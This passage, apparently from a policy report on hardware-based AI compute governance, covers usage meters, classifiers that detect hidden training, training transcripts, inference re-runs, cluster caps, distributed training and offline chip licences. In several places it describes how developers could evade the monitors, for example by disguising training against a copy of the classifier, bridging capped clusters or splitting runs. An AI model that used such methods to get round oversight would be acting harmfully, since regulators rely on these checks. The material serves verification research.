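| Declared training | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Declared inference | 2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Declared total | | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| Sum of signed counts | 10,000 × (9.5 × 10^20) | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Unexplained | | 1.8 × 10^24 |

The unexplained operations are 19 per cent of the total and would be enough to train Chinchilla three times, but they could also have a legitimate explanation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N operations per token, or 2.1 × 10^24 in this example, which is more than all the unexplained operations. Failed runs and small experiments also use operations.

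The verifier can't settle the matter from the counts alone. It would need to see the code, or re-run a small part of the training to find out how many operations each token takes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists duplicated operations among the problems that compute accounting must handle. The meter should also record the number format, because an H100 can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

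Even so, the total limits how large any run could have been. These 10,000 chips performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in the period, so nobody used them for a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time, whatever the unexplained operations were. For an owner of this size, a meter and a signature could be enough to show compliance for the month. For the largest companies, whose totals pass 10^26 within days, the verifier also has to find out what the operations were for.

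### Telling training from other work

Training leaves physical traces that inference does not. Both run a forward pass, but training also runs a backward pass, which takes more computation, and updates the weights at the end of each step. When many chips train one model, they must also combine their results at every step. O'Gara and colleagues expect a frontier run to stand out by the number of chips, their steady use at close to full speed, and the pattern of traffic between them.

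Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well a program could recognise training from readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide. Once a second, they recorded nine values, including power draw, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. None of these reveals a model's weights or data. They recorded about 1,400 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine GPU models. They used the recordings to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

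The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, missing 1.1 per cent of training and wrongly flagging 3.1 per cent of other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy was at least 99.4 per cent for undisguised work. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the GPUs. More detailed counters exist, but reading them with Nvidia's profiling tool makes a program run 13 to 54 times slower.

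A false-alarm rate of 3.1 per cent is high for a large data centre. If 100,000 chips did nothing but inference, the classifier would flag about 3,000 of them in any 30-second window. A verifier could ignore brief alarms and investigate only chips that the classifier flagged for hours. This works if the errors are random, but an unusual inference program might always resemble training.

#### Disguised training

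Rahman and Tajdari also acted as both evader and monitor over five rounds. They devised 20 families of disguises, such as slowing the chip's clock, imitating cryptocurrency mining or inserting a few training steps between many batches of inference. The original classifier detected some of these as little as 6 per cent of the time, and missed at least one completely. After retraining on other disguises, it averaged 95.2 per cent on families it had not seen, excluding those designed with knowledge of the classifier.

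In the last round, the evader could study the classifier. One method was to run a copy of it and train only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30 per cent. Such methods escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. Retraining the classifier on some of them raised its detection rate for the others to between 43 and 87 per cent. A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret, but a prover will want to inspect any monitoring software that runs on its chips. These aims conflict unless the classifier runs somewhere the prover can't read it.

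Disguising training slows it down. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested four disguises on an H200 and found that they cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. A disguised run would then need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such slowdowns make evasion uneconomic at frontier scale. That is plausible for a company competing on price, but less so for a government that considers the model vital to its security. The experiments also used at most eight GPUs, so it is still unknown how well the method works on a cluster of thousands. Larger clusters may make detection easier, because the classifier detected nearly all disguised training that ran on several GPUs.

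All these results depend on the readings being genuine. At present the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could invent them or replay an old recording. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the chip would need a protected path for reading the values, signatures that include a fresh challenge, and secure boot for the monitoring program. The alternative is a sensor that the verifier owns. Gargiulo and Kulp identified the type of work from the GPU's current with 97 per cent accuracy, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compared the current with recordings of the declared work.

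*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that better classifiers may not be enough if training and inference become more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two. A classifier would correctly label the generation of attempts as inference, even though it is part of a training run and takes more than three-quarters of the operations in the earlier example.

### Training transcripts

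To learn what a training run involved, a verifier needs a record of it and a way to check whether the record is true. The best-known proposal is Shavit's training transcript, which contains the training data in the order the developer used it, the settings, the random seed and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The verifier compares the transcript with independent evidence from the chips.

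The firmware would take snapshots of the weights at random moments, because the developer could swap in harmless weights just before a scheduled snapshot. The developer would store each snapshot, and the chip would keep only a hash of it. When an inspector later read this hash, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them.

Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year to train a model with 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Shavit assumes that chips run at their full speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, which makes detection harder because the run then needs fewer of them. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a 30-day period. The probability q that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is therefore

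q ≈ 0.0403 × 0.95 ≈ 0.038

and the probability that s inspections find some is 1 − (1 − q)^s. Sixty inspections a year give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the run crossed the limit proves nothing.

Catching smaller training runs, or monitoring more chips, takes many more inspections. Shavit calculated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips, and Deloitte estimates that manufacturers will make about 20 million AI chips in 2026 alone.

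#### Re-running parts of a training run

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. Shavit instead adopts a method from research on "proof of learning", which lets someone prove they trained a model. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the first of each pair, repeats the training steps in between and compares the result with the second. To protect trade secrets, this check would run on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Before that, the verifier would see only hashes of the transcript.

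*SciCheck*, a framework for verifying training, shows how such a spot-check can work in detail. The developer first commits to all its checkpoints by publishing hashes. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the verifier will repeat, so the developer can't prepare those segments specially. For each segment, *SciCheck* (2026) calculates

e = (distance between the repeated and the claimed final weights) ÷ (distance the weights moved during the repeated segment)

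and rejects the run if e reaches a set tolerance in any of them. Dividing by the distance moved matters because a small discrepancy is more suspicious in a segment where the weights hardly changed.

The compute and storage needed for verification depend on the length of the segments. If Meta had divided the training of its largest Llama 3.1 model into 1,000 segments and a verifier had repeated 50 of them, the check would have used 5 per cent of the original compute, or 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and occupied a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips for 55 days. With 10,000 segments, repeating 50 would have taken five and a half days, but Meta would have had to store ten times as many checkpoints. At 810 gigabytes each for the weights alone, these would have taken up 8,100 terabytes.

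Spot-checks are good at catching widespread cheating and poor at catching a few false entries:

| False segments | Chance that 50 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

A developer who invented most of a transcript would almost certainly fail verification, but one who removed a small set of dangerous documents from the record of ten segments in 1,000 would probably pass. The same weakness affects any proof about training data. A transcript can give strong evidence that a developer used a particular dataset, but it can show that the developer never used forbidden material only if every segment is true. O'Gara and colleagues add that such proofs are difficult in practice because only some of the chips in a large cluster ever handle the input data.

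#### False transcripts

A developer might also construct a false transcript that ends in the right weights. In the simplest version, the developer claims that the weights in a snapshot were the random numbers training started from. Shavit proposes requiring developers to generate their starting weights from a short seed with a known formula, so that the verifier can repeat the calculation. This also stops a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting with the weights from the previous run.

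More elaborate forgeries are harder to rule out. By 2023 researchers had found attacks on the original proof-of-learning method, and Shavit left a provably secure version to future work. He suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. He notes that this is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during training. Reinforcement learning was a small part of language-model training when he wrote, but it has grown since then, which makes this gap much more serious.

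### Why correct calculations give different results

On AI chips, the same inputs often don't give exactly the same output, so repeating a calculation is not a simple test. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

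An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel circuits. The order of the additions depends on the chip's design, the software version and how many requests the chip processes at once. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same model can therefore give different outputs on different GPUs from the same input and random seed. An auditor who only compared outputs could accuse honest developers of cheating.

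In training, the differences accumulate, since each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. This is another reason to repeat short segments. The verifier also has to allow some tolerance, and it is hard to know how much. If the tolerance is too small, honest runs fail, and if it is too large, a cheat has room to alter the calculation. In *SciCheck*, the verifier sets the tolerance by repeating segments of its own honest run, taking the largest error and adding a safety margin.

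Another solution is to prevent the differences. *Verde* (2025) presents a library of common AI operations that fixes the order of the additions on every type of hardware. This can make programs slower, because they can no longer use the order that is fastest on each chip.

### Re-running inference

Checks on inference are further along than checks on training, partly because each answer is short and separate. Inference checks matter for rules on deployment. If a government requires a company to offer only models that have passed certain tests, it needs to know that the company's answers came from one of those models.

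Language models choose each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a seed. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the verifier use the same seed, so the verifier can predict nearly every token. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched in the paper's experiments. When tokens differed, the method measured how far the provider's token was from being the verifier's first choice. A small gap suggests a rounding difference, while many large gaps suggest a different model or different settings.

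Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly detect, from about 300 tokens of output, a provider who had secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits each to save money. The provider did no extra work. The verifier has to run the model, but processing a finished answer all at once is typically three to five times as efficient as generating it. Small deviations were harder to detect when the honest providers used different types of GPU, because the normal differences between GPUs hid them.

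Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, points out that an operator could exploit that remaining tolerance to hide messages in the variation or process undeclared requests alongside declared ones. He therefore tried to eliminate the tolerance. On Nvidia GPUs running ordinary inference software, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit as long as he kept the conditions the same. The exception was software in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which has become rare in inference.

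To reproduce an answer exactly, a verifier needs to know:

- the type of GPU;
- the model's exact weights;
- how the operator divided the model between GPUs;
- all the software versions;
- how many requests the GPU processed together at each step.

Only the last of these changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. The program could help a verifier who doesn't trust the prover's GPUs or can't obtain the same type.

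Sampling reduces the computation needed for checking. If an operator falsifies one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that this takes 3.8 × 10^18 operations for a model with 100 billion active parameters and typical answers, which a single H100 could perform in under three hours. As with training segments, sampling is much less likely to catch rare cheating. If the operator falsifies one record in 100,000, checking 3,200 records gives only a 3 per cent chance of finding a false one.

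Cankaya did not test training. Some programs for the backward pass add numbers in an unpredictable order. Others use a fixed order, and he reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses these. If other developers did the same, verifiers could repeat training segments and require the results to match exactly, which would leave much less room for false transcripts.

With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, a prover can show mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the inputs or having anyone re-run the calculation. These proofs are very secure but still far too slow for frontier models. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe takes about 2,650 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters, while a GPU generates such a token in a fraction of a second.

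### Testing a model without revealing it

Most of what regulators want to know concerns the finished model, such as whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. Ordinarily, either the developer runs the tests and reports the results, or an outside evaluator gets access to the model. The first requires trust in the developer, and the second may expose its weights. A TEE offers a third option:

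1. Both sides inspect the testing program and agree on what it may output.
2. The TEE attests that it is running exactly this program.
3. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the test questions, so that only the TEE can read them.
4. The program runs the tests inside the TEE and releases a signed score together with a hash of the weights.

O'Gara and colleagues see advantages for both parties. The developer doesn't have to show the evaluator its weights, and it can't train the model to answer the evaluator's questions because it never sees them. The hash identifies the tested model, and the inference checks described above could show whether the developer is offering users the same one.

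The arrangement suits tests with fixed questions and automatic marking better than open-ended ones. Human experts often find dangerous abilities by reading a model's answers and trying something new. If the program released those answers, it would reveal more about the model, but the experts would learn little from a score alone.

TEEs also have technical limits. Researchers have found ways to extract information from existing TEEs, often through memory that the protected area shares with the rest of the chip. A frontier model also runs on many GPUs at once, so the protection has to cover all of them and the links between them. O'Gara and colleagues treat networks of TEEs as a subject for research.

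### Split runs and partial reports

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that declared computing follows the rules, and confirming that no undeclared computing is taking place. The chip reports described in this section mainly serve the first task, because each chip can give evidence only about its own computing.

A developer could exploit this by splitting a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally between four cloud companies. Each company's chips would accurately report 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below a limit of 10^26. To discover the full run, the verifier would have to link the four parts. If the developer trained in stages, the final weights at one company would match the starting weights at the next, and the verifier could detect this by comparing hashes, unless the developer had altered the weights slightly in between. If all four sites trained at the same time, they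 would have to exchange updates regularly, and the verifier could look for that traffic. In both cases, someone would have to collect the reports from all four companies.

An owner could also report truthfully on only some of its chips. If it declared 90,000 out of 100,000, its reports would have valid signatures and correct totals, while the other 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. To rule this out, the verifier needs a complete list of the owner's chips and evidence of which ones worked together. Shavit expects that his own design would initially have to exempt some chips from recording snapshots, because AI chips also do scientific computing and the firmware can't reliably distinguish it from AI work. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer agreed to have monitored, and governments would have to press for that share to grow.

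## Checking and limiting which chips work together, and for how long

Even if every signed report from a chip is accurate, the reports may not cover all the chips used in a training run. O'Gara and colleagues therefore look for ways to verify how a developer configured a cluster, especially how many AI chips exchanged data during a run. The same equipment could also cap that number if a government thought the risk was high enough. Both uses rely on the fast links that large training runs have needed so far, but new methods of training across distant sites are reducing that need. Offline licences, which limit how long each chip can work, depend much less on how the chips are connected.

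### Why training needs fast links

At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a developer has to spread each copy of the model over many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another many times during each training step. To train faster, the developer runs several copies at once on different parts of the data. At the end of each step, the copies combine the adjustments they have calculated so they all continue with the same weights.

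Suppose that two groups of chips each hold one copy and that a step takes 10 seconds. Each group has to send 800 gigabytes, or 6,400 gigabits, per step:

6,400 gigabits ÷ 10 seconds = 640 Gbit/s

Data-centre connections commonly run at 400 Gbit/s or more, so two of them can carry this traffic. An ordinary internet connection is thousands of times slower. As long as training works this way, a verifier can treat chips joined by fast links as one cluster and count them.

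### Encrypted links

Operators already have management software that lists the chips in a cluster and shows how they are connected. O'Gara and colleagues consider this the easiest source of evidence from a cooperative owner, but a dishonest owner might be able to alter the list easily. Information from individual devices is harder to falsify but covers only part of the cluster. A server's main processor can detect its own connections, and a network switch can detect whatever is plugged into it.

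Encryption could get round this. If every AI chip encrypted all the data it sent to other chips, a chip without the right key could not take part in the training. A simple version might work like this:

1. Each chip proves its identity by signing a random number with its secret key.
2. A key issuer that the verifier trusts checks the signature against the register of chips and adds the chip to the cluster's list.
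3. The issuer sends the chip the key for that cluster, encrypted so that no other chip can read it.
4. The verifier receives the signed list and compares it with the developer's declaration.

To verify the size of a cluster, the issuer gives a key to every genuine chip and reports the total. To enforce a cap of 1,000 chips, it stops issuing keys after the thousandth. An owner who had agreed only to counting would therefore want assurance that the issuer could not start withholding keys.

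Chipmakers have a commercial reason to add encryption circuits, because encrypted links also stop a thief from copying a model's weights off the cables. Nvidia already advertises protection for the links between its Blackwell chips. But commercial encryption lets the customer connect as many chips as it likes. For verification, the chips would have to accept keys only from the agreed issuer. Chips without encryption circuits could instead require connected chips to prove their identity at random times. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure, presumably because an unlisted chip could exchange data between checks.

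### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit the size of a cluster. The first is a fixed set, in which the manufacturer builds a group of chips into a pod and authorises each chip to exchange data at high speed only with the others in that pod. The pod's connection to the outside is deliberately slow. The chips use a hardware root of trust to test themselves, and they stop working if they find altered firmware or an extra chip.

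A pod like this could still serve users. With the 400-billion-parameter model, 256 chips running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s could process at most about 128,000 tokens a second. At four bytes of text per token, that is only about 4 Mbit/s of outside traffic. But loading a new model of this size at that speed would take more than two weeks, so most owners would need a much faster connection. O'Gara and colleagues leave the size of the pod and the speed of its outside connection as questions for research.

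An adjustable cap limits how many chips can be connected without assigning them to a permanent group. Each chip checks another chip's identity before exchanging data with it and enforces the cap, which only an authorised body such as a regulator can change. A developer with permission for a larger run could get a higher cap without buying new hardware. If the regulator lowered the cap, the chips would drop connections the next time they checked it.

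The cap has to apply to the whole group. If each chip counted only its own partners, a limit of eight would achieve little, because those eight could each connect to others and the group could grow to thousands of chips. The chips would need to share a signed list of members and update it with every new connection.

#### Broken chips and mixed equipment

Clusters also change constantly because parts break. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 failures in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. That is about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At this rate, a pod of 256 chips would have a failure every eight days, and a cluster of 100,000 chips every half hour.

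Some failures require replacing a chip, so a fixed set needs a way to admit replacements. An owner could exploit this by reporting healthy chips as broken. To avoid growing, the pod could delete the old chip's identity whenever it admitted a new one. The verifier might also want the old chip returned, since it could still work elsewhere. Replacement is simpler under an adjustable cap, where the new chip identifies itself and takes the free place.

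Mixed equipment is a problem for both designs. Chips from Nvidia, Google and AMD would need a common way to prove their identity, and chips already in use may have no suitable identity. If new chips rejected connections from old ones, owners could not easily expand their existing clusters, but accepting those connections would make the count incomplete. Network switches could enforce the limit instead, but this might interfere with other kinds of computing that use the same switches.

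### Bridges between clusters

A developer could try to evade the cap by secretly connecting clusters that each stay within it. If the cap is 1,000 chips and the developer wants to use 10,000, it could set up ten permitted clusters, each with its own copy of the model, and tamper with a few chips in each so that they pass the combined adjustments to the other clusters. With 400 Gbit/s connections, two compromised chips per cluster could carry the 640 Gbit/s in the example above, so the developer would need to compromise only about 20 chips. To falsify the usage meters, it would have to compromise all 10,000. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this makes cluster limits easier to defeat than mechanisms an attacker must break on every device.

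The developer might be able to avoid the restricted links without compromising any AI chips, by sending the data through each server's main processor and out over the ordinary network. This would probably slow the training down, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a delay to that route to slow it further. A delay works against chips that exchange data at every step, but does much less against training methods that exchange data rarely. Rahman finds that, with those methods, sending the data takes far longer than any delay on the connection. To counter them, the mechanism would have to limit how much data leaves the server.

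### Training across distant sites

Developers have legitimate reasons to divide a run between sites, such as not having enough electricity at one site. Rahman cites an Epoch AI analysis that found it technically feasible to connect 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and draw 10 gigawatts in total.

Most recent methods for doing this over slower connections belong to a family called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved, combine the changes and continue from the result. The longer they wait between exchanges, the less bandwidth they need. For the 400-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps, the average rates are:

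| Exchange | Time between exchanges | Average rate per site |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10 seconds | 640 Gbit/s |
| Every 50 steps | 8 minutes | 13 Gbit/s |
| Every 500 steps | 83 minutes | 1.3 Gbit/s |
| Every 500 steps, data compressed 100-fold | 83 minutes | 0.013 Gbit/s |

The last rate, 13 Mbit/s, is less than a quarter of the average American internet upload speed, which Rahman gives as 57 Mbit/s. With a 1 Gbit/s connection outside each fixed set, conventional training between pods would be impractical, because the chips would wait almost two hours after every 10 seconds of computing. But if the pods exchanged data only every 500 steps and kept computing during the transfer, the chips would be busy 78 per cent of the time, even without compression.

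#### The largest runs so far

According to Rahman, the largest published DiLoCo-type run is Covenant-72B, from March 2026. Its developers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and let participants join and leave during the run. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the model as broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size. The chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, and the developers compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

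0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, says in a press release that it trained an earlier and larger model with China Mobile. It reports training the model, which it says has 107 billion parameters, over 1 Gbit/s connections in July 2025. It promises to retrain the model publicly and release the weights. Until it does, the parameter count is weak evidence of scale, because it does not show how much data the model was trained on.

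Google's experiments are smaller but allow a more careful comparison. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the method, in which groups of chips never wait for one another. A central program combines the updates that have arrived and leaves out any group that is late or has failed. In tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters, the results roughly matched those of conventional training. For example, a 5-billion-parameter model trained this way used about a hundredth of the bandwidth and averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for the conventionally trained version.

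The method can even have an advantage when hardware fails often. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight separate groups spent 88 per cent of their available time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training. Google's researchers also combined two types of TPU in one run, although the slowest group was 18 per cent slower than the fastest. A developer could likewise combine new chips that enforce a cluster limit with older ones that don't.

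These results don't show that distant sites can train a frontier model efficiently. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The sites' copies of the model also drift apart while they train separately, and combining them wastes some of what each has learned. The time spent computing doesn't reflect this loss, which is usually the largest in Rahman's model and leaves between 15 and 90 per cent of the effective compute. His estimates rest on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, so they are less reliable at frontier scale.

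#### How much this weakens cluster limits

Rahman concludes from his simulations that a well-funded developer could exceed existing compute thresholds using only clusters too small to fall under any proposed reporting rule. A large loss of efficiency would discourage a company with a legal alternative, but might not stop a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a training run split across 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. If this cost 30 per cent more than using one site, a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford it.

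O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken cluster limits and reports on the type of work the most, because both require the verifier to know which chips belong to a run. Licences and location checks should be less affected because they apply to each chip separately.

Experts disagree about whether a fixed set would still help. Rahman says it would block the communication that DiLoCo depends on, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a warning that the usefulness of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable". The arithmetic above supports the second view unless the outside connection is extremely slow. A pod could take part in distributed training at 1 Gbit/s but probably not at a few Mbit/s, a speed at which its owner would struggle to load new models. Fixed sets would still make an evader accept the losses of distributed training, which would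 be some help against companies and less against states.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes a more general objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total state control of distributed computing infrastructure. He considers this unrealistic at best. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that training very powerful models on large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible, so governments can concentrate on data centres. Covenant-72B doesn't refute this, because it was trained over ordinary internet connections but not on ordinary computers. Its weights alone take up 144 gigabytes, six times the memory of an RTX 4090 gaming card.

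*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests responding to distributed training in data centres by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or, if that is not enough, lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Lowering the threshold would make tracking harder and more intrusive. A memory limit works because each site must either hold a whole copy of the model or split one with other sites and send intermediate results over slow connections. Rahman proposes a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and estimates that it would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP run by about half. Most research workstations and single servers would fall below the limit.

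Looking for the traffic is less promising. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could delay exchanges further to hide the pattern. Cloud companies might still see how much data a customer's chips sent and to which addresses, but they would have to pool this information.

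According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, secure processors attached to AI chips could probably detect and prevent distributed training. This would work only on chips that had the processors, so the verifier would still need to know about chips without them.

### Offline licences

A licence limits how much work a chip can do, wherever the chip is and whichever chips it works with. The mechanism has three parts: the licence, a meter that measures use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The throttle could also act on only one function, such as memory transfers.

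The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. He chooses clock cycles as the measure of use. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits, and all AI chips can count them. The count shows how long the chip has been running without revealing what it computed. For a chip that runs at 1.7 GHz, a 30-day licence would allow

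1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10^15 cycles.

Petrie's own example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last this chip just under seven days.

The licence is a small file that contains the allowance, a licence number, a device number and the regulator's signature. Before accepting it, the chip makes three checks:

- **Signature:** The chip's firmware contains the regulator's public key, so the chip can reject any licence that the owner has written or altered.
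- **Licence number:** The number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used. This stops the owner from loading the same licence twice.
- **Device number:** The number must match the chip's own permanent identity, so one licence cannot unlock a thousand chips.

If the licence passes the checks, the chip records the licence's number as used and adds the allowance to the meter, which then counts down to zero. The owner could try to avoid the checks by installing older firmware, so the chip also needs to block downgrades. Even genuine licences can't limit use if the owner can interfere with the meter or the throttle. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree.

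Licences also give the regulator an upper limit on training that holds even when a developer splits a run between sites. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, one chip can perform about 10^21 operations in 30 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 96,000 monthly licences. As with signed operation counts, the regulator would still need other evidence of what the chips did.

Chip companies already sell licences that hardware enforces. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor. A licence can therefore control a chip after its sale. But if such a scheme fails, the seller mainly loses money, and a state trying to train a forbidden model would have far more reason to attack the mechanism than a customer of Intel's would.

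Petrie estimated that a firmware version could be ready for use within a year, including on chips already sold if they had the right security features. He read Nvidia's documentation as suggesting that the H100 did. He expected a more secure hardware version to take two to four years. In May 2026 Rahman wrote that neither offline licences nor fixed sets existed on current hardware, so Petrie's estimate remains untested.

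### How long a licence should last

A regulator that wants to stop a dangerous run needs short licences. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier can perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so a developer that had just loaded 30-day licences could finish the run even if the regulator refused to renew them. Seven-day licences would interrupt the run about a quarter of the way through. The regulator would also have to prevent stockpiling, since two spare licences would let the run continue for two more weeks. Petrie suggests that chips should prove they have used their old licences before the regulator issues more.

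Short licences place greater demands on the hardware and the owner. Petrie proposes recording used licences in one-time fuses, which an owner cannot reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last eight years with 30-day licences and less than two years with seven-day ones. In his basic design, a chip also loses any unused allowance when it loses power. A chip that restarted halfway through a 30-day licence would lose 15 days of permitted work, and its owner would have to request a replacement licence. Chips without secure memory could request new permission at each start, but then they could not restart while the regulator's service was down.

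Occasional mistakes by the issuer would probably be tolerable. If one licence in 10,000 were faulty, the owner of 100,000 chips would have ten unexpected stoppages a month, compared with about 1,440 hardware failures at the rate Meta recorded. A failure that affected every chip at once would be much worse. If the issuer's computers broke down just before a large batch of licences expired, whole data centres could stop, including those that ran hospital or emergency services. Spare licences would protect owners against this, but they would also let owners keep running their chips for longer after the issuer had justifiably refused new licences.

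### Rules without constant reporting

The main advantage of these limits is that the regulator can enforce a rule without continuous information from the owner. A licensed chip does not have to report its code, data or type of work. It doesn't need an internet connection either, because the owner can send the device numbers by email and load the licences by hand. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licences ran out, unless somebody obtained new ones under false pretences. With reporting alone, the regulator would have to notice that the chip was missing and find the person responsible.

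The chip's owner depends on whoever issues the licences, which is why critics call this a "kill switch". The issuer could withhold licences to punish a company, favour its competitors or pressure a foreign government. Petrie thinks chip manufacturers could distribute licences but should not decide who gets them, because they have a conflict of interest. If someone stole the signing key, they could issue valid licences to anyone.

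Requiring several signatures reduces both risks. If a licence needed signatures from any two of three regulators, one stolen key would not be enough to forge it, and no single regulator could block an owner. Two rival states might instead insist that both sign every licence. Neither could then license its own chips secretly, but each could block the other's licences by refusing to sign, perhaps over a dispute unrelated to AI.

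*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for rules enforced by a secure processor beside each chip. An agreed number of parties would have to sign any change to the rules, and a chip might stop working if its owner failed to install an update every three months, for example. To protect owners from increasingly restrictive rules, chips could always return to a permanently approved version that limited only cluster size, so an issuer could never shut them down completely. But distributed training weakens cluster limits more than it weakens other rules, so an owner could escape stricter rules by switching to the permanent version and dividing its training between several permitted clusters.

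## Verifying where a chip is

Location verification shows where a chip is but, unlike cluster limits and licences, does not restrict what it can do. It is the hardware-enabled mechanism closest to widespread use. Nvidia already offers software for it, and a bill before the US Congress would make it one of several accepted ways to show that an exported AI chip has not gone to China. The main method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message and uses that time to estimate how far away the chip is.

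### The delay test

*Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, which sells location checks, argues that AI chips need a different approach from the satellite positioning that phones use. Satellite signals are weak inside buildings, and an owner could feed a receiver false ones. Shao's law journal note *Chip Wall* (2026) divides the available methods into those that rely on the device to report its position, those that infer it from the layout of the network, and those that estimate it from signal delay. An owner can often falsify a reported position or an internet address, but cannot make the delay shorter than the time light takes to cover the distance.

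The delay test has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's registered public key.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

If t is the round-trip time, s is the shortest time in which the chip could sign, and v is the speed of the signal, the maximum distance is

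d = v × (t − s) ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If signing takes almost no time, a round trip of 10 ms means the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. Radio signals travel through air at almost that speed, so a cautious verifier would use the larger figure.

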